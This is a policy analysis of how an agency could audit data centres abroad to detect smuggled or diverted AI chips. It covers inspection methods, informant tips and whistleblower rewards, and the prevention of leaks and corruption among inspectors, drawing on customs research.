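So the inspection was genuine, and the smugglers had arranged it to avoid being cheated. It was more thorough than a typical official visit. The smugglers did not rely on a count of boxes, because $1 million was at stake and they knew the labels were false.

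The network seems to have evaded the export filing check. Between March and May 2025, a shipping company that handled the network's goods declared exports as "adapter" parts that needed no licence. It left the export control number blank and gave a freight facility near Toronto's airport as the final destination. A bill of lading from the same period named a company in Hong Kong as the final recipient. Software could flag the blank field or the conflicting destinations, but someone had to open the boxes to discover that the "adapters" were AI chips.

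Fox also describes an attempt to create paperwork afterwards. Members of the network listed the contracts and invoices they still needed to "fill in", and considered building a website for a shell company. Yuan warned that the dates would not match. An auditor can make this harder by asking for the contract, invoice and proof of payment on the day of the visit, and then confirming the payment date with the bank.

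Yuan and another defendant, Fanyue Gong, have pleaded not guilty and face a jury trial in Houston, according to The Wire China. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

### Making a visit hard to stage

Short notice limits how much an operator can prepare. If it takes ten minutes to label and repack a dummy server, two people can prepare 96 in an eight-hour day and about 1,900 in a month of working days. In a hall of 1,000 servers, a day's notice would leave most of the work undone. But short notice would not stop a smuggler who keeps dummies ready, and in the Super Micro case dummies had allegedly been available since August. The operator has to keep someone on call who can let auditors in and escort them. The agency can make this easier by clearing auditors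 with site security in advance, without saying when or where they will go.

Auditors should wait until they arrive to choose serial numbers, and should choose them from the seller's records, since an operator's own inventory can leave out missing chips. The operator then has to find each chip quickly, which requires an inventory that links serial numbers to racks. A large cloud company probably has one already, but a small firm may have to create one. The auditor should read the number electronically from the running chip, because stickers can be moved and a number printed inside a server is hard to see without switching the machine off and opening it.

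A dummy server can't calculate, so the auditor can expose it by giving each selected chip a short task and having it sign the answer with its key. A smuggler might connect a dummy to the internet and pass the task to the real chip in China. The auditor can detect this by timing the reply over a cable in the same room. The signal should take far less than a millisecond, whereas a round trip between Malaysia and China would take about 20 milliseconds.

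If each server is out of use for half an hour and an H100 rents for $3 an hour, testing the sample of 57 servers from the earlier example costs the operator $684 in lost rent. The cost is higher if the servers are jointly training a model, because stopping one can stop them all. In that case, the auditor could stay with the machines and wait until the operator next saves its progress. Boxed servers are the hardest to test, because a warehouse may lack the power to run them. The auditor can seal a few, chosen by serial number, and take them to a data centre for testing.

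Repeat visits can catch an operator who borrowed chips for the first visit or sold some afterwards, but they add little if auditors repeat a method that has already failed. The alleged dummies appeared at two inspections four months apart, and a third count of boxes might have missed them too. A second visit should therefore include at least one test that the operator has not seen.

Auditors can shorten later visits by putting tamper-evident seals on servers they have tested, but the seals get in the way of repairs. If 5 percent of chips fail each year, a hall with 8,000 chips needs about 400 replacements a year, more than one a day. The operator would have to record every broken seal, and the auditor would have to check the removed chips too.

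Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that US officials secretly placed location trackers in shipments they considered at high risk of diversion. The shipper can't prepare for this check because it doesn't know about the tracker. The method puts no burden on honest buyers, but a tracker in the packaging stops being useful once someone repacks the goods, as Company-1 allegedly did.

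### Chips in the right place, working for the wrong customer

An operator can pass every check described so far while committing a violation. Suppose a hall in Malaysia holds 1,000 H100s. The timed replies are fast, the serial numbers match and the chips calculate correctly. If 800 of them are running a Chinese company's work over the internet, the operator needs a licence under the November 2026 rule, but no check on possession will reveal that use. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises this objection to location tracking, with the example of a chip in Singapore that might serve a US company or an intermediary with ties to China. The objection is correct about use, but location checks still reveal chips that have left Singapore.

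Possession leaves a physical object to examine. Use leaves mostly records, and the operator writes many of them. An auditor would want to see at least four kinds:

- Contracts and identity checks, which name the customer and its owners.
- Invoices and bank payments, which show who paid and for how much computing.
- Scheduling logs, which show which chips ran which customer's work, and when.
- Login and network logs, which show where users connected from and where they sent data.

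Auditors can test whether the records are complete by adding up chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. In a 30-day month, 1,000 chips provide 720,000 chip-hours. Suppose invoices and the operator's own work account for 590,000, and the logs show the chips as idle for the other 130,000. If a busy chip draws 0.7 kilowatts and an idle one 0.1, the chips should have used about 426 megawatt-hours. If the meter shows 500, the extra 74 megawatt-hours are equivalent to about 171 of the supposedly idle chips working all month for an unrecorded user.

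Power use varies with the type of work, and the meter may include cooling, so this method will only reveal large discrepancies. It also fails if the forbidden customer appears in the records under another name. A Chinese company could rent through a front company in Singapore, pay from a local bank account and connect through a server there. All four kinds of record would then be consistent but misleading. The auditor would have to find out whether the front company has the staff, money and business to justify renting 800 chips, and who really controls it.

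Operators can also alter logs. Auditors can compare the logs with records that banks, network providers and customers hold, or require operators to send encrypted copies to an outside party every day so that later changes can be detected. Customers can fairly object to auditors seeing the content of their work, but names, payments and chip-hours are enough for most of these checks, and auditors can ask for more only where these details do not match.

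### Permission to inspect abroad

Most of the chips that the US worries about are in countries where its officials have no power to enter a building. CBP has the same problem in foreign ports and deals with it through the Container Security Initiative, which began in 2002. Under this programme, CBP officers ask host countries to examine containers. The programme is reciprocal, and Canada and Japan have stationed officers in US ports.

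Foreign governments have a reason to cooperate, because CBP can keep unexamined containers off US-bound ships, and a port loses business if its containers can't sail to the US. What these governments allow still varies by country. Benedict reports that CBP has installed scanners across the border in Canada but may not be able to do so in Mexico.

BIS can apply similar pressure, because buyers need future chips. Under a policy it announced in October 2022, if a host government prevents an end-use check for 60 days, BIS begins the process of adding the company to its Unverified List, which restricts what exporters can send the company. After another 60 days, BIS begins moving the company to the stricter Entity List. This penalises refusal, but 60 days is long enough to stage a visit. BIS also has no power over delivered chips equivalent to keeping a container off a ship.

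Standing agreements would allow much shorter notice. A government could consent once to a fixed number of visits a year. Its officials would accompany the auditors but learn the address only on the day of the visit. This is similar to CBP's practice, in which officers are already at the port when a suspicious container arrives. The arrangement would require more people in the region than BIS's single export control officer.

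Exporters can also write inspection rights into their sales contracts. Super Micro's August 2025 audit was a private one of this general kind, and its alleged failure shows why the agency would still need to set the method and receive the results directly. Timed replies do not require sending anyone, though a host government could order data centres to block them.

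## Using tip-offs from insiders

A tip-off is information about a violation that an insider gives to the inspectors. A worker who repacked the servers, for example, may already know what an auditor would need weeks to discover. A tip-off can lead inspectors to a site that neither the risk score nor the lottery would have picked. But it can also be false, and acting on it can expose the person who gave it.

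### How much inspectors learn from informants

Customs services use informants, but it is hard to tell how much they depend on them. The World Customs Organization has a database of more than a million records, but its reports are based mainly on seizure data that member countries submit voluntarily. Some officers may also record a search prompted by a tip-off as a routine check to protect the informant, which would make tip-offs look less important than they are.

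Even a complete breakdown of seizures by method would not show what officers had missed. Suppose officers inspect 10,000 containers because of the containers' risk scores and find contraband in 70, then inspect 100 that informants named and find it in 30. Tips account for 30 percent of seizures and only about 1 percent of inspections, so they are clearly an efficient way to choose containers. But these figures would be the same whether smugglers had sent 200 loads that year or 2,000.

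Many people who work in shipping could tip off customs about smuggling. The World Customs Organization's *Unprecedented scale of criminal infiltration of global cargo supply chains* (2025) analysed more than 2,600 drug seizures and found that over two-thirds of the shipments involved someone employed in the maritime cargo chain. Some of these people worked with the gangs for money and others under duress, and those under duress may be more likely to inform.

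Better figures exist for fraud inside companies. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43 percent of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. Employees gave 55 percent of the tips, and customers and vendors almost a third. Tips have been the most common detection method in every edition since 1996.

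The survey has the same limitation as seizure data, because ACFE counts only frauds that its members investigated. The comparison with customs is also loose, because a bookkeeper's colleagues can see the books, while few of the people who handle a sealed container know what is in it. A data centre is more like an office in this respect, since its staff work with the same machines every day.

A few chip cases have begun with tips. The $390 million server case in Singapore started with an anonymous tip, according to IAPS's *Issue Brief* on a US whistleblower bill. In another case, an outside research firm, TechInsights, took apart a Huawei chip and found that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had apparently made it, although US sanctions barred Huawei from buying from TSMC. By then Huawei had used front companies to obtain more than 2.9 million chip dies, the pieces of silicon at the core of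 each chip.

### What a tip does to the odds

The value of a tip depends on how much more often people report violators than honest firms. Suppose again that 20 of 1,000 data centres break the rules. In a year, 10 percent of violators attract a tip, compared with 0.2 percent of honest sites. A tip is then 50 times as likely if the site is guilty:

odds after the tip = 1/49 × 50 = 50/49, a probability of about 51 percent

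The agency would receive about four tips a year, and two of them would be right. If people reported 2 percent of honest sites instead, the ratio would be only 5, and the agency would still get its two right tips along with about 20 wrong ones. The chance that a reported site was in violation would then be 9 percent.

The agency's prior knowledge of the site also matters. The next table uses the earlier score, which flags 61 sites, 12 of them violators.

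| Site | Chance of a violation before the tip | After a weak tip (ratio 5) | After a strong tip (ratio 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the score | 20% | 55% | 92% |
| Not yet scored | 2% | 9% | 51% |
| Scored but not flagged | 0.9% | 4% | 30% |

A strong tip about a harmless-looking site is therefore a better lead than a high score without a tip. It is also a lead the agency could hardly have got any other way.

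The flagged row assumes that the tip adds information that is not already in the score. If a competitor reports a firm only because it is new and ordering a lot of chips, the score probably already reflects both facts. Tips can also duplicate each other. Two independent weak tips about a site that the agency has not scored raise the chance of a violation to 34 percent, but two emails from the same person under different names should raise it no more than one would.

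### When a tip names the ship but not the container

Customs officers sometimes get credible information that one container on a ship holds contraband, without learning which one. Hoogstrate and Klaassen consider a ship with 5,000 containers, each with its own probability of holding the contraband.

If officers can unload the whole ship first, they should open the containers in order, from most to least likely to be the right one. Suppose they use the records to pick out 250 containers that together have a 60 percent chance of including it. Searching those first, they need about 1,125 inspections on average to find the right container, compared with about 2,500 if they choose at random.

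If there is no room on the dock, officers have to decide about each container as it leaves the ship. If they open only the 250 risky ones, they have a 40 percent chance of missing the contraband. To be certain of finding it, they would have to open each container until they did, about 2,500 on average if the containers come off in an order unrelated to risk. The information saves the most work when officers control the order of the search.

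Officers may also open the right container and miss the contraband. Hoogstrate and Klaassen show that officers should next inspect the container where they are most likely to find it, given the earlier failures. Suppose a container has a 10 percent chance of being the right one and a search finds hidden goods 80 percent of the time. If officers search it and find nothing, they should open every unsearched container with a chance above 2 percent before searching it again.

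All this assumes the tip is true. If officers thought it had a 50 percent chance of being true, then searched the 250 risky containers perfectly and found nothing, that chance would fall to 29 percent. At some point it is better to stop and inspect another ship.

A tip about chips might name a distributor but not the customer who is diverting them. Auditors can then list the distributor's customers and visit them in order of risk, because data centres, unlike containers, stay in place during the search. Servers waiting in a freight warehouse can be shipped out in the meantime, so auditors should look there first.

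### Capacity, speed and grading

An agency that commits all its visits in January cannot follow up a tip in March. In the example, where about four strong tips arrive a year, holding back seven of the 50 visits would be enough to follow up every strong tip in about 19 years out of 20. The agency can use any leftover visits on flagged sites towards the end of the year.

With about 22 weak tips, visiting every reported site would use up nearly half the programme and find two violators. The agency should instead put tips and scores on the same scale, and visit a reported site only if it is more likely to be in violation than the least suspicious site already on the schedule. The agency may be able to settle whether a weak tip deserves a visit by calling the power company or checking export records.

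Some tips lose their value within days. In the Super Micro case, a large batch of servers allegedly went to China within about three weeks. If the agency had taken 60 days to decide whether a tip about the first shipment was credible, it would have decided more than a month after the last shipment. The agency therefore needs a duty officer who can ask for a hold on the same day that a tip about goods in transit arrives. A tip about an installed cluster can usually wait a few days while the agency checks it.

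Police and intelligence services commonly grade the source and the information separately, since a source's reliability doesn't determine whether a particular report is true. An audit agency could also measure how accurate each kind of source is. If auditors confirm 30 of 100 tips from former employees and the base rate of violations is 2 percent, the likelihood ratio for such tips is (30/70) ÷ (2/98), or 21. This only works if auditors don't select the most promising tips to follow up, and if their inspections catch most violations.

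Competitors know the market well enough to notice a suspiciously cheap seller, but they also gain if auditors disrupt a rival's business. BIS has encouraged such reports by offering firms leniency in future cases if their information leads to action against someone else. The legal alert *A New Era of Export Control and Sanctions Enforcement* warned that it was unclear how aggressively companies might use this policy against competitors. A baseless report earns no leniency, since that depends on an enforcement action, but a company may still file one to disrupt a rival.

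The agency can reduce that temptation by asking for facts it can check, such as serial numbers or a bill of lading, and by not telling the competitor whether a visit followed. Even when a competitor's tip is strong, the agency should not publicly suspend sales until it has made an unannounced visit, which does little harm by comparison.

### Hiding the informant among other audits

A firm that gets a visit will wonder whether someone talked. Suppose people report 1 percent of sites each year and auditors visit every reported site, plus a share of the others by lot. The chance that a given visit followed a tip is:

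0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × share visited by lot)

| Share of other sites visited by lot | Chance that a visit followed a tip |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 2% | 34% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 20% | 5% |

These figures fit a firm with no particular reason to expect a tip. A violator has one, because it knows what its staff have seen. In the earlier example, people reported 10 percent of violators each year. If a violator knows that rate, a visit is much stronger evidence that someone reported it. The next table assumes 50 visits a year to 1,000 sites, including five visits to sites drawn by lot from the unflagged sites.

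| Violator's site | Chance of a visit without a tip | Chance that a visit followed a tip |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the score | 74% | 13% |
| Not flagged | 0.5% | 96% |
| Not flagged, with 10% of such sites visited by lot | 10% | 53% |

Informants who report harmless-looking sites help the most, but they are also the easiest to identify. A small programme cannot protect them with random visits alone, because visiting 10 percent of the unflagged sites would take 94 visits a year.

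Auditors can better hide a tip by acting on it during a visit that would have happened anyway. If every buyer gets one unannounced visit in the year after a large delivery, auditors can bring that visit forward when a tip arrives, and the firm learns very little from the timing. On site, they should check a broad sample before checking the rack that the informant named.

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel, 2019) extends the argument by modeling an inspector who depends on reports from someone the wrongdoer can threaten. If inspectors come after every report and never otherwise, the wrongdoer can threaten to punish the informant if they ever come. When the threat works, the wrongdoer never has to carry it out, because the informant stays silent and no inspection follows.

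The inspector can weaken the threat of retaliation by sometimes inspecting without a report and sometimes not inspecting after one, so that an inspection is a less reliable sign that someone reported. The wrongdoer then has to either punish people who may have said nothing, which takes a lot of resources, or let some informants go unpunished. The inspector still has to respond to reports often enough to make reporting worthwhile.

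In the last row of the table, visiting only half of the reported sites would lower the 53 percent to about 36 percent. That is a large sacrifice, since half of the good tips would go unused. Auditors of data centres can often get a similar benefit by delaying a visit for a random number of weeks, which makes it harder for the firm to connect the visit with whoever recently saw something. Delay is too risky when the chips are about to be moved.

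The same model is a reason to doubt that the number of reports measures compliance. A year without tips may mean that nobody broke the rules, or that insiders who knew of violations were afraid to report them. If reports rise after an agency starts protecting informants better, violations may well have fallen.

### Who would know about diverted chips

Smugglers need help to move hundreds of servers, and each helper sees a different part of the scheme.

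| Who | What they might notice | What would make their tip easy to check |
|---|---|---|
| Freight and warehouse staff | Servers going into unmarked boxes, or out to a new destination | Photographs, shipping numbers, dates |
| Installers and repair technicians | A hall too empty for what the company bought, or servers that don't work | Serial numbers, rack positions |
| Sales and finance staff | Orders too large for the buyer, or payment by an unknown company | Invoices, emails, bank details |
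| Cloud engineers | A customer whose work and logins come from somewhere other than its declared location | Account names, job logs |

Freight staff would have been well placed to tip off the authorities in the Super Micro and New Jersey cases, where workers allegedly repacked or relabelled the goods. In another alleged smuggling case, Fortune reports that one conspirator told another to delete every reference to China, and the other replied that they had already shared the details with other people.

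Warehouse staff see no sign of forbidden remote use, so only the cloud engineers are likely to know about it. An engineer who has dealt with the real customer behind a front company may be an auditor's best source.

### What the United States already pays

Crowell & Moring's *Whistleblower Incentives on the International Stage* traces rewards for customs informants in the US to a 1791 law on duties on distilled spirits. Today, US customs law lets the government pay an informant up to 25 percent of what it recovers, capped at $250,000 per case, which is about the price of one server with eight H100s.

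| Scheme | Reward | Does it cover a tip about diverted chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Customs award | Up to 25% of the recovery, capped at $250,000 | Only if someone also broke customs law |
| False Claims Act | A share of the recovery | Only if someone also defrauded the government |
| Treasury's anti-money-laundering scheme | 10–30% of penalties | Only if the tip also leads to a money-laundering or sanctions case |
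| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act (proposed) | 10–30% of the fine collected | Yes, if someone pays a fine |

The False Claims Act lets whistleblowers, insiders who report wrongdoing, sue on the government's behalf. Whistleblower Network News' *Empowering Whistleblowers Is the Key to Combating Wildlife Crime* describes one such customs case, in which a clothing wholesaler paid $1 million after ignoring signs that its importer was understating the value of goods. These suits accounted for about 90 percent of the $2.2 billion recovered under the Act in 2022, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say*. Grunewald and Fist want Congress to allow whistleblower suits for export violations too.

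The Treasury scheme comes closest to covering chips. Greenberg Traurig explains that informants can get a share of export penalties, but only if their information also leads to a qualifying money laundering or sanctions case. A tip that led only to a BIS fine against a reseller would earn no reward. JD Supra reported that the Justice Department added a pilot programme in August 2024 for tips about corporate crime, including some trade violations.

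The size of the reward matters because informants risk a lot. Suppose a warehouse manager could lose $600,000 in future earnings by speaking out, and a tip has a 20 percent chance of leading to a reward. The reward would have to exceed $3 million to justify the financial risk alone. The customs cap is far below that. If the reward were 10 percent of the fine, the government would have to collect $30 million to pay that much. BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of a transaction, so the case would have to involve at least $15 million worth of chips, or about 60 servers. If the reward were 30 percent, 20 servers would be enough.

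For smaller cases, protection from retaliation probably encourages more people to report than money does. Many informants act out of anger or conscience and may need only a safe way to report.

### The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act

Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced a bill in April 2025 that would have BIS reward informants. They modelled it on the whistleblower programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. Grunewald (2025) reports in *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* that the SEC has paid informants more than $2.2 billion. In one case, three informants shared $83 million after Merrill Lynch settled for $415 million. Grunewald says the programme's effect on violations is understudied, although existing research suggests that it reduced fraud in financial reports.

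The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). A House committee had approved the House version 43 to 1 in April, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). The bill was still pending in the House in June, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026), and the House appears not to have voted on it since. It was not among the three chip bills expected in the Senate's annual defence bill, according to a July news report reproduced in the Office of Sen. Banks' *Tech* (2026).

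The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would pay informants, including foreigners, 10 to 30 percent of the fine collected. Informants could report anonymously, including through a lawyer, but BIS could require their names before paying. The Commerce Department would have 60 days to judge whether a report was credible and, if so, to open an investigation. It would also have to update the informant every 90 days, though it could leave out anything that might harm an investigation.

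The bill as introduced offered rewards only for penalties above $1 million. The U.S. Senate text has no such minimum, which makes it more useful against small resellers. But it has other gaps:

- The department "may" pay a reward, so an informant who takes the risk has no guarantee of getting one.
- The clause on awards mentions fines but not forfeited goods. If BIS seized $30 million worth of chips from a shell company that could not pay a fine, the informant would get nothing.
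- People who learn of a violation through compliance or audit work generally have to report it inside the company and wait 120 days to qualify. The exceptions cover obstruction of an investigation and "significant financial harm", which fits fraud better than a threat to national security.

The last of these matters because compliance staff are often the first to grow suspicious, as they allegedly did at Super Micro. If an employee there had reported the accused co-founder internally, more servers could have left during the 120 days.

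Money for the programme may also arrive more slowly than its supporters expect. IAPS argues that existing penalties, with a median of $29 million a year since fiscal year 2011, would let the programme grow within a year or two. But under the U.S. Senate text, the new fund would receive only fines from cases that depended on a whistleblower or began with one. Until such cases bring in fines, BIS would have to pay for staff and publicity out of its own budget.

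### False reports, retaliation and informants abroad

Large rewards could attract false reports. *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (Givati, 2015) shows that the best reward rises with this risk, up to a point. If honest employers can also be accused, they benefit less from obeying the law, so a higher reward is needed to deter violations. But when false reports are likely enough, the necessary reward would attract so many of them that it is better to offer none, even though some employers will then break the law.

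This makes it especially valuable to discourage false reports in ways that take few resources. Under the U.S. Senate text, informants must swear to their information under penalty of perjury to get a reward, and BIS can ban people who repeatedly file reports that are not credible. The SEC has similar rules.

Rewards can be worth offering even if they make tips less accurate. Suppose they raise the share of violators reported from 10 to 30 percent and the share of honest sites reported from 0.2 to 2 percent. The agency then gets about 26 tips a year instead of four, and only 23 percent are right. But it reaches six violators instead of two, and the tips still have a slightly higher hit rate than the risk score. An agency with 50 visits could check every tip, but one with 20 would have to ignore some.

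People might also stage violations to claim rewards. Grunewald replies that they would lose money, since a conspirator who paid a $10 million fine could recover only $1 million to $3 million of it. An employee could profit by causing an employer to break the rules, but he knows of no example in comparable programmes. Paying rewards only from collected fines helps protect against staged violations, so if Congress also allowed rewards based on forfeited goods, it should exclude informants who supplied or owned those goods.

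Surveys suggest that most whistleblowers report internally first, even where they could claim a reward without doing so (Iwasaki, 2025). IAPS puts the share at three-quarters for the SEC's programme in fiscal year 2021. Companies therefore have less reason to worry that staff would go straight to the government and deny them the chance to fix a problem. For chip smuggling, the larger danger may be that an internal report reaches the person responsible for it.

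Retaliation is harder to prevent, especially abroad. A worker who won a case under the US Senate text would get their job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and legal costs. A technician in Malaysia would have to sue in a US court, which could enforce those remedies against an employer in California but might have no practical way to make a Malaysian employer comply. Despite its duty of confidentiality, the government may also have to reveal an informant's identity to a defendant in a public proceeding. For people outside the US, anonymity and well-disguised audits are likely to matter more than the right to sue.

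Grunewald considers violators without a US presence the most serious difficulty. BIS may need a foreign government's help to collect a fine from a small reseller in Singapore or Malaysia, and the reseller may not have the money. But he says server makers and large distributors often do have US assets. That is a good reason to set up the programme, but it means rewards will work best against the companies that already have the most to lose. Local staff at shell companies would have more reason to speak if they received a modest payment for any tip that led BIS to diverted chips, even if no one paid a fine.

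Foreigners do use such programmes. The SEC has received reports from more than 130 countries, according to IAPS, and the Singapore tip came even though the US offered no reward for export cases. People in China would take a much greater risk, since the authorities there could treat a report to a US agency as a crime, so an audit programme should expect most of its tips to come from the countries that chips pass through.

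BIS also needs staff to act on the tips it receives. IAPS points to a 23 percent increase in funding for fiscal year 2026 and argues that insiders would bring more and better leads. A tip with serial numbers and an address can save investigators weeks of work. But unless BIS has someone to read reports as they arrive, rewards will mainly produce a backlog, and informants who hear nothing back are unlikely to report again.

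### Informants under an AI treaty

Proposals for international agreements on AI give insiders a larger role, because a government could hide violations from foreign inspectors more easily than from its own engineers. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes among the ways rival states could check on each other. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would protect people who report violations such as hidden chips or undeclared data centres.

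Such protection is hard to make credible when the violator is a government, because a state that secretly breaks the treaty will not enforce its whistleblower law against itself. The informant would need a way to contact the inspectorate that the state could not monitor, and would probably need to move abroad with close family.

Governments could also invent informants to justify searching a rival's most sensitive sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a challenge inspection, but the executive council can stop it by a three-quarters vote if it considers the request frivolous or abusive. An AI treaty could use the same rule and let inspectors start with claims they can check from outside, such as those about a building's power supply, before they ask to go in.

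## Preventing leaks and corruption in the inspection system

A leak occurs when someone inside the inspection system tells a firm that a visit is coming or how the agency chooses its targets. A violator who has been warned has time to borrow chips, set out replicas or move a forbidden customer's work elsewhere.

### What insiders at ports can supply

Europol, the EU's police agency, reported in *Criminal networks in EU ports* (2023) that drug traffickers were corrupting people with access to port or shipping systems to get the reference codes that drivers need to collect containers. Customs staff can offer traffickers more, because they know which containers their colleagues have picked for examination and can sometimes release one.

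Corruption remains a problem at Dutch ports. *Drugs gangs adapting as customs faces cuts, chief tells MPs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports on a paper that Nanette van Schelven, the head of Dutch customs, sent to parliament in October. She pointed to arrests of customs staff for corruption, but her "first concern" was that criminal networks were increasingly willing to use violence and were putting pressure on individual officers. Periodic staff screening is slow to introduce, and the service faces budget cuts. Its officers seized 19,332 kilos of cocaine in the first half of 2026, 20 percent more than a year earlier, but seizure figures don't measure how much corrupt colleagues let through.

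An audit programme for AI compute would hold similar secrets.

| What an insider could supply at a port | Equivalent in an audit programme | What a violator could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The code that releases a container | Approval to lift a hold on a shipment | Move the goods before anyone checks them |
| The containers picked for examination | The sites due for a visit, and the dates | Hide the evidence in time |
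| The rules behind the risk score | The same | Keep the score low |
| A friendly inspector | The same | Pass the audit without hiding anything |

A warning can be worth far more than an auditor earns from a visit. The reseller in the earlier example would forfeit a $125,000 gain and pay a $750,000 penalty if caught. If a visit has an 80 percent chance of exposing the violation, a warning is worth up to $700,000 to the reseller.

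### How leaks make violations look rare

Suppose an agency audits 20 of 1,000 sites a year, chosen at random, and 100 of the 1,000 are in violation. This base rate is higher than in earlier examples, to keep the numbers simple. Inspectors find every violation at the sites they visit unless the operator has hidden it. In the second column, half the violators learn of a visit in time to hide the violation.

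| | No leak | Half the violators warned |
|---|---|---|
| Violators visited in a year, on average | 2 | 2 |
| Violations found | 2 | 1 |
| Hit rate | 10% | 5% |
| Violators the agency would estimate among all sites | 100 | 50 |
| Chance of a year without any findings | 12% | 36% |

The leak halves both detection and the agency's estimate of how common violations are. In the agency's records, a warned violator looks the same as an honest firm. A manager who trusted the hit rate might conclude that the programme was deterring smugglers and schedule fewer visits.

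The false results also distort later choices of which sites to inspect. Each staged pass improves the violator's record, which lowers its risk score and may qualify it for less frequent inspection under a continuous sampling plan. A risk model trained on past inspections will count the violator as an example of an honest site.

Repeat visits can catch a violation that inspectors missed by chance, but a violator with a reliable source inside the agency passes every visit.

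An agency could look for leaks by keeping some visits secret from most of its staff and comparing their hit rate with that of its other visits. But to have a good chance of telling a 5 percent hit rate from a 10 percent one, it would need about 430 visits of each kind, which would take more than 40 years at 20 visits a year. A quicker method is to use decoys, telling different groups of staff about different visits that the agency does not intend to make and then watching whether chips at one of those sites go offline. Chips also go offline for innocent reasons, so this would only justify investigating the group that was told about that site.

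### Detecting corrupt assignments in Madagascar

Large customs services can detect some corruption statistically. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) did so at Toamasina, Madagascar's main port. About 16 inspectors worked there, each earning roughly $11,000 a year and overseeing the collection of $17 million in taxes. In a 2017 national survey, only 6 percent of inspectors said customs punished unethical conduct, and nearly a third said businesses regularly threatened them.

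Importers at Toamasina file their declarations through customs brokers. To prevent brokers from choosing a friendly inspector, the customs computer was supposed to give each new declaration to the inspector on duty with the fewest waiting. Faster inspectors would get more declarations, but each inspector's share should have been about the same for every broker. The researchers therefore calculated:

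excess share = inspector's share of one broker's declarations − inspector's share of all declarations

Suppose an inspector handles 8 percent of all declarations. The average broker filed 173 in half a year, so the inspector should have received about 14 of that broker's declarations. If the inspector received 30, their share would be about 9 percentage points higher than expected, and a result that high would occur by chance about once in 20,000 times. With 16 inspectors and 46 brokers, there are 736 pairs to test, so a few will look suspicious by chance. The researchers used simulations to flag only pairs whose excess was very unlikely to be due to chance.

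The researchers found that about 10 percent of declarations went to an inspector who handled the submitting broker's declarations suspiciously often. These declarations carried higher taxes and were more likely to understate the value of the goods, yet inspectors cleared them faster and recorded fraud less often. The pattern held after the researchers allowed for workload and for how well the inspector already knew the broker. They found no suspicious pairings of inspectors and brokers for untaxed goods, where nobody had a reason to pay a bribe.

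Without the scheme, the average suspicious declaration would have brought in $2,962 (26 percent) more, and the port's total tax revenue would have been 3 percent higher. In a typical half-year, two inspectors accounted for 55 percent of the losses. The inspector responsible for the largest losses still collected $6.5 million, well above the average of $4.8 million, because the scheme sent that inspector the most valuable declarations. An audit agency that rewarded its staff for the number of chips they verified could likewise reward the wrong people.

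Chalendard and colleagues infer that brokers paid IT staff or the port manager to send declarations to preferred inspectors, though the researchers did not observe any bribes. In support of this, an outside auditor found that staff used the system's administrator account several times a day, although such accounts are normally used a few times a year. The test would miss bribes that brokers paid after a properly random assignment, so the true cost of corruption was probably higher.

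Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues (2020) found that better information helped curb customs fraud in Madagascar, but that corruption seemed to weaken the effect. Similarly, a more accurate risk score for data centres would achieve little if the auditor had taken a bribe.

The World Bank says any customs agency could repeat the test with its own administrative data. An audit programme for AI compute would have too few visits for it. If a cloud company gets ten visits a year and each is randomly assigned to one of ten auditors, there is still about a one in eight chance that some auditor will make at least four of the visits.

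### What happened when an outsider made the draw

After seeing the early results, Madagascar's customs service punished several inspectors and suspended the head of its IT department. On 18 November 2017 it gave the job of assigning inspectors to GasyNet, an outside firm that already scored declarations for risk, and the suspicious pairings almost disappeared.

The manipulation returned about four months later. Customs IT staff had found a way to keep some declarations from reaching GasyNet, so it could not randomly assign inspectors to them. They withheld 1,275 of 17,736 declarations, or 7 percent, though some of these probably belonged to honest brokers who happened to file at the same time. Hardly any suspicious pairing occurred among the declarations that GasyNet did receive. Tax revenue had risen at first, but the gains did not last. Chalendard and colleagues estimate that revenue over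 the year after the change would have been 2.6 percent higher without the new manipulation, a loss nearly as large as before.

GasyNet could identify the withheld declarations by comparing those it had assigned with those customs had cleared, much as officers compare a ship's stow plan with its manifests. But the manipulation was discovered only around November 2018, about eight months after it began. A random draw can't select items missing from its list, so an audit agency should have someone outside the agency compare the list used for each draw with a second record, such as chip manufacturers' sales files. These checks should happen about once a month, because corrupt staff in Madagascar took only four months to find a way around the reform.

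### Drawing late, by a method others can check

If an agency draws its random sites before the year begins, as suggested earlier, the names could leak at any time over the next twelve months. It can avoid this by fixing the list and the method in advance and working out the names only when it needs them:

1. Before the year begins, the agency fixes its list of sites and the number of visits, and chooses a secret number. It gives an outside overseer a digital fingerprint of all three. A fingerprint is a short code that would change if anyone altered the data, but does not reveal the data.
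2. Each week, an independent body publishes a random number that nobody could have predicted.
3. The agency's software combines the public number, the secret number and each site's entry on the list into a new number for each site. Auditors visit the sites with the lowest results.
4. After the year ends, the agency gives the overseer the list and the secret number, and the overseer repeats every draw.

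The public number keeps the agency from arranging the result, which operators can't calculate without the secret number. The fingerprint stops staff from swapping in a different list or secret number later. If the secret number leaks, a violator can work out the week's visits, but only after the public number appears. Two officials can each hold half of the secret number, so a violator would have to bribe both to get it.

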